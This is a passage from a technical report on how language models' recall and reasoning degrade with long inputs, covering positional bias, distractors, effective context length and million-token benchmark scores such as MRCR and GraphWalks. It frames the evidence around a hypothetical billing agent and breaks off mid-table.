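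Thinking did not protect models in the same way when the request moved. With unsolved filler at 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 18, 34 and 54 points respectively with thinking on, while GLM-5.1 lost 50 with it off. One possible reason is that a model can pick the wrong problem and then reason carefully about it.

Reasoning doesn't reliably reduce the effect of option order when no answer is correct, either. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated how much the order of options swayed the choices of four models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. When the models explained their reasoning first, the estimated bias grew in three of them, including Llama 3.1, where it rose from 0.172 to 2.628. In Qwen 3 it changed direction, from 0.305 to −1.141. These models are small and the prompts only asked for an explanation, so the result may not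 carry over to large models with trained thinking modes. It is still relevant to attitudes, because a judgement about a user often has no correct answer that further reasoning could check.

Long inputs can also shorten a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B wrote an average of 8,003 tokens of reasoning when given mathematics problems alone and 3,762 when the problems came with a long input. A remedy that depends on extended reasoning may therefore be less effective in long contexts, where it is most needed.

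### Near the limit of the window

The billing agent's context at token 850,000 fills 85% of a million-token window, whereas Liu and colleagues used inputs of a few thousand tokens. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, tested whether the U-shape survives as the window fills. They took six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and filled between 6% and 100% of each window. The relevant text came first, in the middle or last. From the three accuracies they computed the strength of the U-shape:

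(first − middle) + (last − middle)

The measure is zero unless both differences are positive. For GPT-3.5-Turbo in the 2023 experiment, it would be 22.0 + 9.4 = 31.4 points if the 10th place is treated as the middle.

The U-shape was strongest in inputs that filled up to half the window. In fuller windows, text at the start lost some of its advantage, but text at the end did not. At full length, Llama-3-70B reasoned best about text at the end and worst about text at the start. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-context tests, similarly found that in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally favoured text near the end and often recalled a fact from the middle better than one from the start. The advantage of the start also depends on a model's design. *Mixing Matters* (2026) compared several families of architecture and found that all of them favoured the end of the input but differed in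 how they treated the start.

On this evidence, an accusation 6% of the way through a nearly full window would be where recall is worst. But the largest windows in the study by Veseli and colleagues were about 125,000 tokens, and a test much closer to a million tokens gave a different result.

McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, inserted 20 invented exchanges, such as Joey signing up for banjo lessons, at even intervals into the script of the television series *Friends*. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking turned off, correctly answered all 26 questions about them at every length tested, up to about 970,000 tokens, or 92% of its limit. A score of 26 out of 26 is still compatible with a true accuracy of about 90%. The facts were also distinctive, had no distractors and shared words with the questions. The test nevertheless shows that a model can retrieve a fact from near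 the start of an almost full window.

A fact's position in the input seems to affect whether a model finds it more than whether the model can reason with it. Veseli and colleagues paired each true-or-false reasoning question with one that asked only for a stated fact. When a model got the factual question right, it got the reasoning question right 72 to 82% of the time, depending on the model. When it got the factual question wrong, it got the reasoning question right 35 to 52% of the time, roughly what guessing would give. Reasoning accuracy depended much less on position when only the cases with correct factual answers were counted.

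### Competing passages

Misleading text also affects the model more when it is in a favourable position. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) studied systems that search a collection and paste the best matches into the prompt. When they moved one relevant passage among four weak distractors, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B varied between 79.0 and 82.7%. They then moved a strong distractor, one that looks relevant but lacks the answer. The model should have declined to answer, but it answered 36 to 44% of the time when the distractor was at either end, compared with 28 to 34% when it was in the middle.

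Real searches return both relevant passages and distractors near the top, with at least one strong distractor in the first ten results for more than 60% of questions. Putting the top results in the positions the model favours therefore helped the distractors as well as the relevant passages. With the top five results, Qwen scored 71.7% when the researchers arranged them by its preferences and 71.0% when they shuffled them. No arrangement differed significantly from shuffling for any of the four models. These results show that the benefit of a favoured position depends on the other passages in the prompt. They do not show that position is unimportant in long inputs, because the prompts held only five or ten passages.

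A long episode with one user contains many competing passages. If the user has thanked the billing agent several times since the accusation, a question about how the user has treated the agent would have several plausible sources, and the thank-you messages would have the advantage of being nearer the end.

### Influence without a question

Moving a fact gives good causal evidence about cued recall, because the experimenter controls the fact's position and changes little else. But none of the experiments above tests uncued influence, because in each one the model has to find either the evidence or the request to answer.

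Standing rules are a somewhat closer test of whether models use information unprompted, since a rule should shape work that never mentions it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that research on position mostly uses questions with a single target, whereas a rule in an agent's configuration file always applies. The little evidence on rules does not show the U-shape. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) gave models lists of instructions and found no consistent relationship between an instruction's position and whether models followed it. However, those lists were short, and a rule, unlike a quarrel described in the input, is an explicit instruction.

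Rahimi and colleagues made their next-word measurements without asking the model a question. Scrambling the text barely changed the pattern in each layer (correlations were above 0.99), so the pattern came mainly from the model and not from the meaning of the words. But their windows were 10 words long, or 50 in a follow-up, and a word's contribution to the next word is very different from a quarrel's effect on a design review.

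An experimenter could test uncued influence directly by comparing episodes with and without the accusation at several depths, but detecting a small effect would take many episodes. If review lengths had a standard deviation of 20% and the accusation shortened reviews by 2% (both figures are invented), an 80% chance of detecting the effect at one depth would require about 1,570 reviews with the accusation and as many without it. Five depths would require about 15,700 reviews. At 850,000 tokens each, the inputs would total more than 13 billion tokens, although software that reuses the shared parts of the context would reduce the computation.

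## Experiments that lengthen the input and keep the task the same

Moving a fact changes its depth but not the length of the input. Other experiments keep the question and the facts needed to answer it the same, add text, and record how the score changes. If a model correctly answers 95 of 100 questions with 1,000 tokens of input and only 70 of the same questions with 100,000, the added text has reduced the number of correct answers by 25.

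Adding text to lengthen the input can also introduce passages that resemble the answer, and it moves the facts further from the question if it is placed between them. An experimenter has to control for both to measure the effect of length alone. Many benchmarks don't, and some also give the model a harder problem at greater lengths. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) notes that mixing these changes makes the effect of length hard to isolate.

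### Measuring an effective length

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on 13 kinds of computer-generated task at six input lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. It defined a model's effective length as the longest at which the model beat the score of Llama 2-7B, a small model, on 4,000-token inputs. Nearly all the models did almost perfectly on a simple needle test, but only about half beat the Llama score at 32,000 tokens, a length within every model's nominal window. The models are now several generations old, but researchers still use the tasks.

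One task is variable tracking. A line in the input sets X1 to 12345, a later line sets X2 equal to X1, another sets X3 equal to X2, and the model must list every variable with the value 12345. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran a six-step version on three Qwen3 models. Verma also ran two other tests on the smallest model, a needle test with four needles in fixed positions and a test of finding the most common words in the input. The table shows correct answers out of 30.

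| Input length in tokens | Four needles, 8B | Common words, 8B | Tracking, 8B | Tracking, 14B | Tracking, 32B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | 30 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 16,000 | 30 | 29 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| 28,000 | 30 | 27 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

At a threshold of 85%, the effective length of Qwen3-8B is at least 28,000 tokens for needles and common words, but between 2,000 and 16,000 for tracking. Verma left out the tracking result at 8,000 tokens because the records disagreed. For the two larger models, the effective length for tracking is at least 28,000 tokens, the longest input tested. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model nearly the same size as Qwen3-8B, also scored 30 out of 30 at every length, so size alone does not explain the difference. But with only 30 trials at each length, a model that makes occasional errors could still get a perfect score.

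A modest decline at each step could produce the drop from 30 to 9. If the steps succeed independently, a model that gets each one right 82% of the time completes all six 30% of the time.

Verma discarded an earlier needle test because its results made no sense. The model found all the needles 85% of the time when there were eight, but only 25% of the time when there were four. The program that placed the needles had put more of them near the end of the input in the eight-needle version, which made that version easier when it was supposed to be harder.

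### Questions that share few words with the answer

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Chroma develops retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts are unreliable, but it published its code so others can repeat the tests.

The first experiment varied how closely a needle matched the question. The filler was either essays by the investor Paul Graham or research papers. For the essays, the question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" Chroma wrote eight needles that answered it, some in nearly the same words and others more loosely. It measured the match with embedding models, which turn a text into a vector representing its meaning. It then computed the cosine similarity between the needle's vector and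 the question's, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Similarity ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the essay needles. Chroma placed each needle at 11 positions in inputs of eight lengths.

As inputs grew longer, accuracy fell faster for needles that matched the question less closely. In short inputs, the better models answered correctly from all the needles, so they understood the looser wording and had trouble with it only when the input grew. The needle's position made no notable difference, which fits the small gaps Li and colleagues found in newer models.

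*NOLIMA* (2025), a benchmark by Modarressi and colleagues, removes nearly all wording shared by the question and the needle. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is a statement that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Chroma objects that 72.4% of the question-needle pairs require such outside knowledge, so the benchmark tests two abilities at once. But Chroma's own needles varied mainly in wording and ambiguity, and accuracy followed the same pattern.

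Recent scores show how much the wording can matter. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, while its score on an ordinary question-answering task fell from 86.4% to 77.0%. Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0% on NoLiMa and from 85.2% to 75.4% on the other task. The paper's method, which adjusts the position encoding to suit the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1%. The model evidently had the knowledge to answer some questions it had been getting wrong, but was not connecting the question with the needle.

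A past insult rarely shares words with the current task. To connect the accusation with the review of the invoicing page, the billing agent would need an association such as "this user blames me for faults, so I should put my warnings in writing." NoLiMa's questions at least indicate that the answer is somewhere in the text, but the request for a review doesn't. NoLiMa scores therefore probably overstate the agent's chance of making the connection.

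### Distractors and neutral filler

In its second experiment, Chroma used a needle that closely matched the question and wrote four distractors. One gave the best advice from a college professor instead of a classmate, and another gave advice from a classmate that the writer no longer believed. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and these drops grew larger as the input got longer. Some distractors misled the models much more often than others.

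The models also failed in different ways. GPT models were the most likely to give a confident answer taken from a distractor. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 more often replied that they could find no answer. In a long episode, an answer taken from a distractor could attach a complaint to the wrong person, while a failure to find an answer would leave the complaint out.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found that adding text barely reduced accuracy if the text did not resemble the answer. Liu told five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters that the secret code of the river was 4821, surrounded that sentence with random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, and asked for the code at the end. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 96 to 100% of the questions correctly with up to 32,000 tokens of this filler. Three of the other models did about as well with up to 4,000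 tokens, and the fifth fell to 91% at about 2,000.

Liu then replaced the neutral filler with sentences of the same form, such as one giving the secret code of something else. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11 and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. But the new sentences named things from a list of only 51 nouns, so some gave the river a different code. At 2,048 tokens, one such sentence typically cut the probability of the expected code to about a quarter of its value in a short input, and six or more cut it to about 3%.

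Much of this loss is weak evidence about the models, because nothing in the text marks 4821 as the true code. Once the river has two codes, the question has no single right answer. At 32,000 tokens, the average input contained about 50 rival codes. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens without a rival code, accuracy stayed at 97 to 100% even though the filler had the same form as the needle. Every longer input had at least one rival code, so the test cannot show whether similar sentences about other subjects reduce accuracy more at greater lengths. Chroma's distractors provide better evidence of a real failure, because a careful reader could rule them out.

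Liu also measured the share of attention that the eight most relevant heads gave to the needle. Across about 126,000 trials on the five models, this share accounted for 35 to 58% of the variation in the loss, compared with 2 to 8% for the logarithm of the length. The loss for Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed near zero until the needle's share dropped to about 0.35, then rose steeply. This fits the dilution arithmetic, in which a few tokens that match almost as well as the needle matter more than thousands that match badly. However, Liu did not change the attention directly, so the result is a correlation.

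In Chroma's third experiment, models did better when the sentences of the filler essays or papers were shuffled throughout the input than when they stayed in order, even though one might expect a stray sentence about writing advice to stand out more in a coherent essay. Kelly Hong, one of the Chroma researchers, calls the improvement slight in a talk annotated in hamel.dev's *P6* (2025). Chroma has no explanation for it. An agent's real history is mostly coherent, so tests with shuffled filler may slightly overstate how well the agent would find something in it.

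### Chat histories and copied words

The Chroma experiment closest to a real conversation with a user draws on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about past conversations with an assistant. Chroma selected 306 questions and gave each model two versions of the conversation history for each one. The full version averaged about 113,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the question. The trimmed version held only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens.

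Every model did significantly better with the trimmed history. Thinking mode raised scores on both versions but did not close the gap. The gap was widest for the Claude models, mainly because they declined to answer when they were unsure. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the history did not give the dates when asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomato saplings.

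The comparison shows what a user loses by leaving a long history in the context, but not how much of the loss is due to length. In the full version, the model has to find the relevant messages before reasoning about them, and some of the other messages are distractors. No real system can count on having the trimmed version, because someone who already knew the question chose what to keep.

In Chroma's last experiment, models had to copy a list of 25 to 10,000 words, which required no search. The list repeated one word throughout, except for a single different word, such as "apples" in a list of "apple". Every model became less accurate as the list grew, and models were better at putting the different word in the right place when it came early. The output in this task grows with the input, so a longer list gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and its mistakes become part of the context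 it continues from.

At around 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B sometimes stopped copying and wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach. This is weak evidence of boredom or any other attitude to the task, since Gemini models given the same kind of list produced fragments of web addresses and strings of meaningless syllables.

Hong reports that no model was best at every task. Claude Sonnet 4 led on copying and GPT-4.1 led on finding needles, so a ranking of models by context rot would depend on the task.

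### Length without distraction

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the need to search for evidence as well as the distractors. They put the evidence for each short problem at the very start of the input, the question at the very end, and Paul Graham's essays in between. The problems were adding three of 50 listed numbers, school mathematics, multiple-choice questions on many subjects (the MMLU test), and programming.

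In a separate run, the models had to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without error, as many as with short inputs, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. A model can thus quote a passage perfectly on request and still use it poorly. However, because recitation was tested separately, the result doesn't show that the model found the evidence while solving the problems.

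Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank space to rule out distraction. They also tried masking the filler, which hides it from attention but leaves the evidence and the question as far apart as before. The model then attends to the same tokens as in the short version, but with a gap in their position numbers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler.

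| Model and filler | Adding numbers | School mathematics | Multiple choice | Programming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B, masked | −50.0 | −19.6 | −21.1 | −50.0 |
| Mistral-7B, masked | −34.0 | −15.1 | −11.8 | −7.9 |
| GPT-4o, blank | 0.0 | −7.0 | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0, blank | 0.0 | +6.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 |

The two commercial models lost much less accuracy than the small open ones, but they were tested with blank filler instead of masking, so the results are not strictly comparable. A third commercial model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost 6 points in mathematics and 67.6 in multiple choice. Its multiple-choice accuracy fell to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it had probably stopped answering in the required form. The published figures for Claude on adding numbers and on programming are identical at every length, which suggests a copying error.

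The distance between the evidence and the question can't explain the whole decline either. When Du and colleagues put the blank space first and the evidence directly before the question, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17.

Liu disputes that these controls measure length. Models aren't trained on gaps of thousands of empty positions, so masking may disrupt them in a way that ordinary text would not. In the test with the river's code, masking 32,000 tokens of random numbers lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points, while leaving the same numbers visible didn't lower it at all. Blank space also lowered accuracy. On multiple-choice questions with about 4,000 tokens of filler, the same model scored 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with blank space, compared with 59.1% without filler.

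The objection is strong against the claim that length hurts even with nothing to distract the model, but weaker against the practical claim that long inputs hurt reasoning, because Du and colleagues also found large losses with visible essays. Llama's accuracy at adding numbers started at 96%, and most of the loss came within the first 7,000 tokens. Liu found visible filler harmless mainly in a test of finding one sentence, and accepts that length may still affect reasoning.

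Du and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by having the model recite the evidence and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. This raised Mistral's mathematics score from 35.5% to 66.7% when the input included about 26,000 tokens of essays, so the model could already retrieve the information it needed from the long input.

### When longer tasks are also harder

Real documents make it harder to keep the task constant. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks that require a model to learn something new from its context, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for a fleet of delivery drones. Without the contexts, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a sample of the tasks, so a model cannot rely on what it learned in training.

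Most of the models solved roughly 25 to 35% of tasks with contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, and 5 to 10% with contexts above 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longest contexts, with 16.2%. But the tasks differ at each length, and Dou and colleagues point out that applying knowledge from a large body of material is harder in itself.

The strict marking exaggerates the drop as well. An answer counts only if it meets all of its criteria, which average 16.6 per task. If a model met each criterion independently 93% of the time, it would solve about 30% of tasks. At 85.6%, it would solve 7.5%. So a fall of about seven points on each criterion could look like the loss of three quarters of the model's ability.

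*ProgramDistill* (2026) shows how a drop in scores caused by harder tasks can look like an effect of context length. Nine models worked on programming tasks that required chains of repairs, each depending on the last. Longer chains came with longer contexts and lower scores. But beyond four repairs, the contexts grew little while the scores kept falling. Among runs of the same task, those with longer prompts scored slightly higher, if anything (a correlation of +0.11).

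Longer input can also hurt accuracy more on harder problems. *Reasoning Shift* kept the mathematics problems the same and changed only the irrelevant input, and accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard problems. A few hundred tokens of irrelevant text sometimes shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%. Adding turns to a chat history also shortened it gradually. The same interaction between length and difficulty may cause part of the drop on CL-bench, but its design makes it impossible to tell how much.

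### An early event that is still in the context

Like the evidence in these experiments, the billing agent's accusation is still in the input, with a great deal of text after it. By the dilution arithmetic, later quarrels with the same user should obscure the accusation more than database logs would. Liu's results fit this prediction, but they come from small models and inputs of at most 32,000 tokens. Most of the experiments stopped at or below 128,000 tokens, and none included the leading models of late 2026. The larger or newer models often lost less performance, so the results for the smallest models are a poor guide to how much a current agent would lose.

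The gap between reciting a passage and using it matters more for attitudes than any of the scores. Llama-3.1-8B failed on problems it could recite, even though the question depended on the recited text. A review of an invoicing page does not depend on the accusation, so accurate recall is even weaker evidence about the accusation's effect on the review.

To test whether an accusation's influence on an agent fades as the context grows, an experimenter could compare episodes with and without the accusation at several lengths, varying only the amount of ordinary work before the final request. Each length needs its own runs without the accusation, because a long context can itself change the agent's work.

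Suppose, using invented figures, that after 10,000 tokens the agent's reviews mention an average of 8.0 flaws without the accusation and 7.0 with it, and that after 850,000 tokens they mention 6.0 without it and 5.8 with it. The accusation's effect has shrunk from 1.0 flaw to 0.2, and context rot explains why both averages fell. Someone who looked only at the episodes with the accusation would see the fall from 7.0 to 5.8 and might wrongly conclude that resentment had built up.

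## How current models score at one million tokens

The best evidence for inputs close to a million tokens comes from the scores developers publish when they release a model, mainly on two tests, MRCR and GraphWalks. CorpusQA, a research benchmark, adds an older comparison on questions about whole collections of documents.

### MRCR: the fourth of eight poems

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) gives the model a long artificial chat in which a user makes nearly the same request several times, among many other requests. The model then has to reproduce one particular reply. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, a leaderboard page, gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". In the version with eight needles, the chat might contain eight different poems about tapirs, scattered among stories about tapirs and poems about frogs.

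That request matches all eight poems equally well, so to pick out the fourth, the model also has to know their order. It could count repeats as it reads, since the causal mask lets the tokens of the fourth request attend to the first three. A thinking model could instead list all eight in order before it answers. A model that found every poem and picked one of the eight at random would score slightly above 12.5%, because OpenAI grades an answer by how closely its text matches the right one, and a wrong poem can earn a little credit.

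### GraphWalks: following links

GraphWalks fills the context with a list of links between nodes, which have random strings of hexadecimal characters as names. A tiny example with shortened names has five links:

a1 → b2, a1 → c3, b2 → d4, c3 → d4, c3 → e5

One kind of question asks for a node's parents, the nodes that link directly to it. The parents of d4 are b2 and c3. The other kind asks for a breadth-first search, which visits every node one step from a starting point, then every node two steps away, and so on. The nodes exactly two steps from a1 are d4 and e5.

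The parents question is close to a needle test, because d4 appears both in the question and in every link the model needs. In the search, the question mentions only a1, so the model has to find b2 and c3 before it can look for the links that lead on from them.

The score is the F1, which combines precision (the share of the named nodes that are right) with recall (the share of the right nodes that the model named):

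F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the model answers the search question with d4 alone, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67.

### CorpusQA: an answer computed from every document

The questions in *CorpusQA* (January 2026) require a calculation over a whole collection of documents. For example, a model might be given 200 company reports and have to find the average revenue of the companies that cut staff last year. No passage states the answer, so the model has to find each company's revenue and whether it cut staff, then average the revenues of those that did.

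A longer collection makes this task harder even for a model that reads distant text as well as nearby text. Suppose each report is 5,000 tokens long and the model reads any report correctly 99.5% of the time, wherever it appears. The model would read all of the roughly 25 reports that fit into 128,000 tokens correctly 88% of the time, but all 200 reports in a million tokens only 37% of the time.

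### The scores

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports GraphWalks results for four models. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards, and only selected partners can use Mythos. OpenAI reports MRCR v2 results for GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table also includes an older open model, MiniMax M1 40K, on the easier, two-needle version of MRCR. All scores are percentages, with the input length in brackets.

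| Test | Model | Shorter input | Longer input | Published | Source |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| MRCR v2, eight needles | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 (256K–512K) | 96.3 (512K–1M) | Autumn 2026 | OpenAI |
| MRCR v2, eight needles | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 (256K–512K) | 73.8 (512K–1M) | Autumn 2026 | OpenAI |
| GraphWalks, parents | Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 (256K) | 97.5 (1M) | June 2026 | Anthropic |
| GraphWalks, parents | Claude Mythos Preview | 99.9 (256K) | 95.5 (1M) | June 2026 | Anthropic |
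| GraphWalks, parents | Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 (256K) | 83.3 (1M) | June 2026 | Anthropic |
| GraphWalks, parents | GPT-5.5 | 90.1 (256K) | 58.5 (1M) | June 2026 | Anthropic |
| GraphWalks, search | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256K) | 79.4 (1M) | June 2026 | Anthropic |
| GraphWalks, search | Claude Mythos Preview | 85.7 (256K) | 74.3 (1M) | June 2026 | Anthropic |
| GraphWalks, search | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256K) | 68.1 (1M) | June 2026 | Anthropic |
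| GraphWalks, search | GPT-5.5 | 73.7 (256K) | 45.4 (1M) | June 2026 | Anthropic |
| CorpusQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.19 (128K) | 50.73 (1M) | January 2026 | *CorpusQA* |
| MRCR, two needles | MiniMax M1 40K | 76.1 (128K) | 58.6 (1M) | Undated | LLM Stats |

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the table is a record of slightly older models.

Every model scored lower on the longer input, but the size of the drop varied widely. In the longer range, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% on MRCR and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%. At a million tokens, MiniMax M1 40K scored only slightly higher than a model would by finding both poems and picking one at random.

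On GraphWalks, GPT-5.5 lost about 30 points on both parents and search questions between 256,000 and a million tokens. Mythos 5 lost 2.5 points on parents questions and 11.7 on search questions. At 256,000 tokens, Mythos 5 made almost no errors on parents questions. In four of five runs over the whole set, it missed only one node, in the same problem each time. But it scored only 91.1% on search questions. If it looked up links in a search as reliably as it found parents, a chain would need more than 200 lookups before accuracy fell that low. Failed lookups therefore probably explain little of the shortfall. The model more likely loses track of the search, for example by forgetting which nodes it has already visited.

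On the search task, Mythos 5 has an effective length of 256,000 tokens if the threshold is 80%, and a million tokens if it is 79%. On the parents task, it passes both thresholds at a million tokens.

Part of Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall on CorpusQA, from 80.19% at 128,000 tokens to 50.73% at a million, may come from the larger number of documents. By the reasoning about company reports, its score would drop to about 17% at eight times the length even if it read each document just as well. The assumptions behind the 17% are strict, because some questions don't depend on every document and some answers would still be correct after a small misreading. Still, the fall alone does not show that Gemini read distant text less accurately. MiniMax-M1-80k scored only 11.63% at a million tokens. Both models are old by now, and their scores are a poor guide to how a current model would do.

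### Why one needle is weak evidence

CodingFleet, a website that compares models, collected scores at a million tokens for four models from the spring of 2026. The scores are second-hand, but they let readers compare simple retrieval with harder retrieval.

| Test at 1M tokens | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One needle | 96 | 89 | 99 | 78 |
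| Eight needles | 74 | 56 | 89 | 41 |
| MRCR v2, eight needles | 74.0 | 32.2 | 26.3 | – |

Gemini 3 Deep Think scored highest with one needle, at 99%, and lowest on MRCR. A buyer who saw only the one-needle score would have expected the model to use its whole window.

A single needle is usually a distinctive sentence that shares words with the question, and almost nothing else in the context closely resembles it. By the dilution arithmetic, it can therefore keep a large share of the attention weight even among a million tokens. In MRCR, the other seven poems compete equally with the target for that weight. Single-needle scores were also already near their ceiling in much earlier tests by Hsieh and colleagues and by McKinnon.

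Requiring more needles makes the test harder partly because each one is another chance to fail. If an answer counts only when all eight needles are right, a model that finds each one independently 96% of the time succeeds 72% of the time. That is close to GPT-5.5's 74%, so its lower score with eight needles may not mean that the needles interfered with one another. MRCR requires only one reply, so a low score there must have another cause, such as confusing the eight replies or declining to choose one.

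### Why scores from different sources don't line up

Developers test their models with different amounts of reasoning. OpenAI publishes the highest score a model reached at any effort setting, while Anthropic averages five runs at default sampling settings. Taking the highest of several scores slightly inflates the result. If a model's true score were 95% at each of five settings and each measurement had a standard error of one point, the best of the five would average about 96.2%. A bigger problem for users is that a model running at low effort may do much worse than the published maximum.

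Developers may change the test itself. Anthropic altered the GraphWalks prompt to ask for nodes at exactly a given depth, because the original could also mean all nodes up to that depth. In the small graph above, a model that took "two steps from a1" to mean "up to two steps" would answer b2, c3, d4 and e5, and would score 0.67 despite reading the graph perfectly. Anthropic also gives full marks for an empty answer when no node qualifies, whereas the published scoring gave zero.

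OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on GraphWalks itself, at a very high reasoning setting. If it used the original prompt and scoring, some of the 34-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 on the million-token search comes from the difference in prompt and scoring. Each model's decline between the two lengths is more trustworthy, because its developer presumably used the same rules for both.

What counts as "one million tokens" also varies. OpenAI's longer MRCR range starts at 512,000 tokens, and if the chats are spread evenly over it, the average is only about 750,000. Anthropic's million-token GraphWalks problems are too long for the million-token limit on its public service, so customers can't reproduce the result. The tokenizer may be the reason. Roberts and colleagues found some of the largest differences between tokenizers on strings of digits, and a graph of hexadecimal names is almost entirely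 such strings. A problem that one company counts as a million tokens could be many more tokens for another company's model.

Second-hand tables add errors and sometimes mix scores from different models. CodingFleet gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 76% on MRCR v2 at a million tokens, while the news site AIgazine gives 78.3%. CodingFleet also lists Opus 4.6's GraphWalks scores in its column for Opus 4.7, even though the two versions perform very differently on MRCR, where Opus 4.7 scored 32.2%. CodingFleet attributes the drop to calibration. If this means that Opus 4.7 more often declined to answer when it was unsure, as older Claude models did in Chroma's tests, the score reflects its caution as well as its ability to retrieve information from the text.

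The leading developers also report results on different tests, so these figures can't be used to rank GPT-6 Astra against the Claude models. Under long context, OpenAI reports only MRCR for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic reports only GraphWalks for Mythos 5. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 listed neither. Its long-context section contained only ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program.

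### Recall and combination

On recall, the gap between nominal and effective context length is closing fast. When GPT-6 Astra's MRCR scores came out, the software developer Simon Willison suggested that OpenAI may have overcome a long-standing problem. This seems right for the kind of recall that MRCR measures, since the model scored 96.3% in the upper half of its window despite the test's many close distractors. Mythos 5, from a different company, also did well on a different task, scoring 97.5% on parents.

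Combining many passages remained harder in mid-2026. The model that scored 97.5% at finding parents scored 79.4% on the search, with the same graphs and scoring. This is better evidence for a persistent gap than CorpusQA, whose published scores come from older models and whose task grows with the input. But the gap may not last long either. Mythos 5 was 11.3 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on the million-token search, and 79.4% is already far above GPT-5.5's 45.4%. A longer search is also harder for reasons unrelated to distance, since a model might lose its place among hundreds of nodes even if the whole graph came just before the question.

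A lawyer can expect the best models to find the fourth version of a clause from a long negotiation, but should still check the result when asking for every inconsistency between 300 contracts. The claim that current models "use only a fraction of their window" is therefore too broad.

### What high scores establish about the accusation

The billing agent's user might ask at token 850,000, "What exactly did you answer the fourth time I complained about a missing table?" This is almost an MRCR question, and a model like GPT-6 Astra would probably reproduce the reply. The model can still retrieve the information when asked, so if an early event has no effect, the reason isn't that the model can no longer read it.

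The accusation may still have no effect on the review of the invoicing page. The scores come from models that had time to reason and could search the context in writing before answering, but a request for a design review gives the agent no reason to start such a search.

Poor scores would not rule out an influence either. A model that returns the third tapir poem when the user wanted the fourth has confused the order of the poems, but it may still have detected that the user keeps asking about tapirs. Likewise, an agent that confuses one complaint with another could still treat the user as someone who complains a lot. Forming an attitude from many similar events takes less precision than MRCR requires, but repetition can't help with an accusation made only once.

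Researchers could adapt MRCR to test this. They would make one of the user's early messages insulting in half of MRCR's long chats, and end every chat with a request for a poem on a new subject. If the final poems differed in warmth or length between the two halves, the insult would have affected them even though the request didn't refer to it. The best models have already shown they can retrieve text from that far back.

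## What long agent runs show, and what remains of an early event

In most of the tests so far, someone other than the model wrote the long input. An agent writes much of its own input, because its commands, reasoning and messages become part of its context. It also chooses which files to open, so two agents with the same task can end up with very different contexts.

### The same task in a larger environment

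In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) enlarged an agent's environment without changing its instructions. In one task, the agent collects the dates of all final exams from a university's course pages and emails and enters them in a spreadsheet. A generator adds courses, announcements and irrelevant emails until the text the agent would need to read reaches a set length. Each of the 15 tasks has five random versions at each length, so each score is based on 75 runs. A run passes only if the final state of the environment is correct. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed.

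| Model | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
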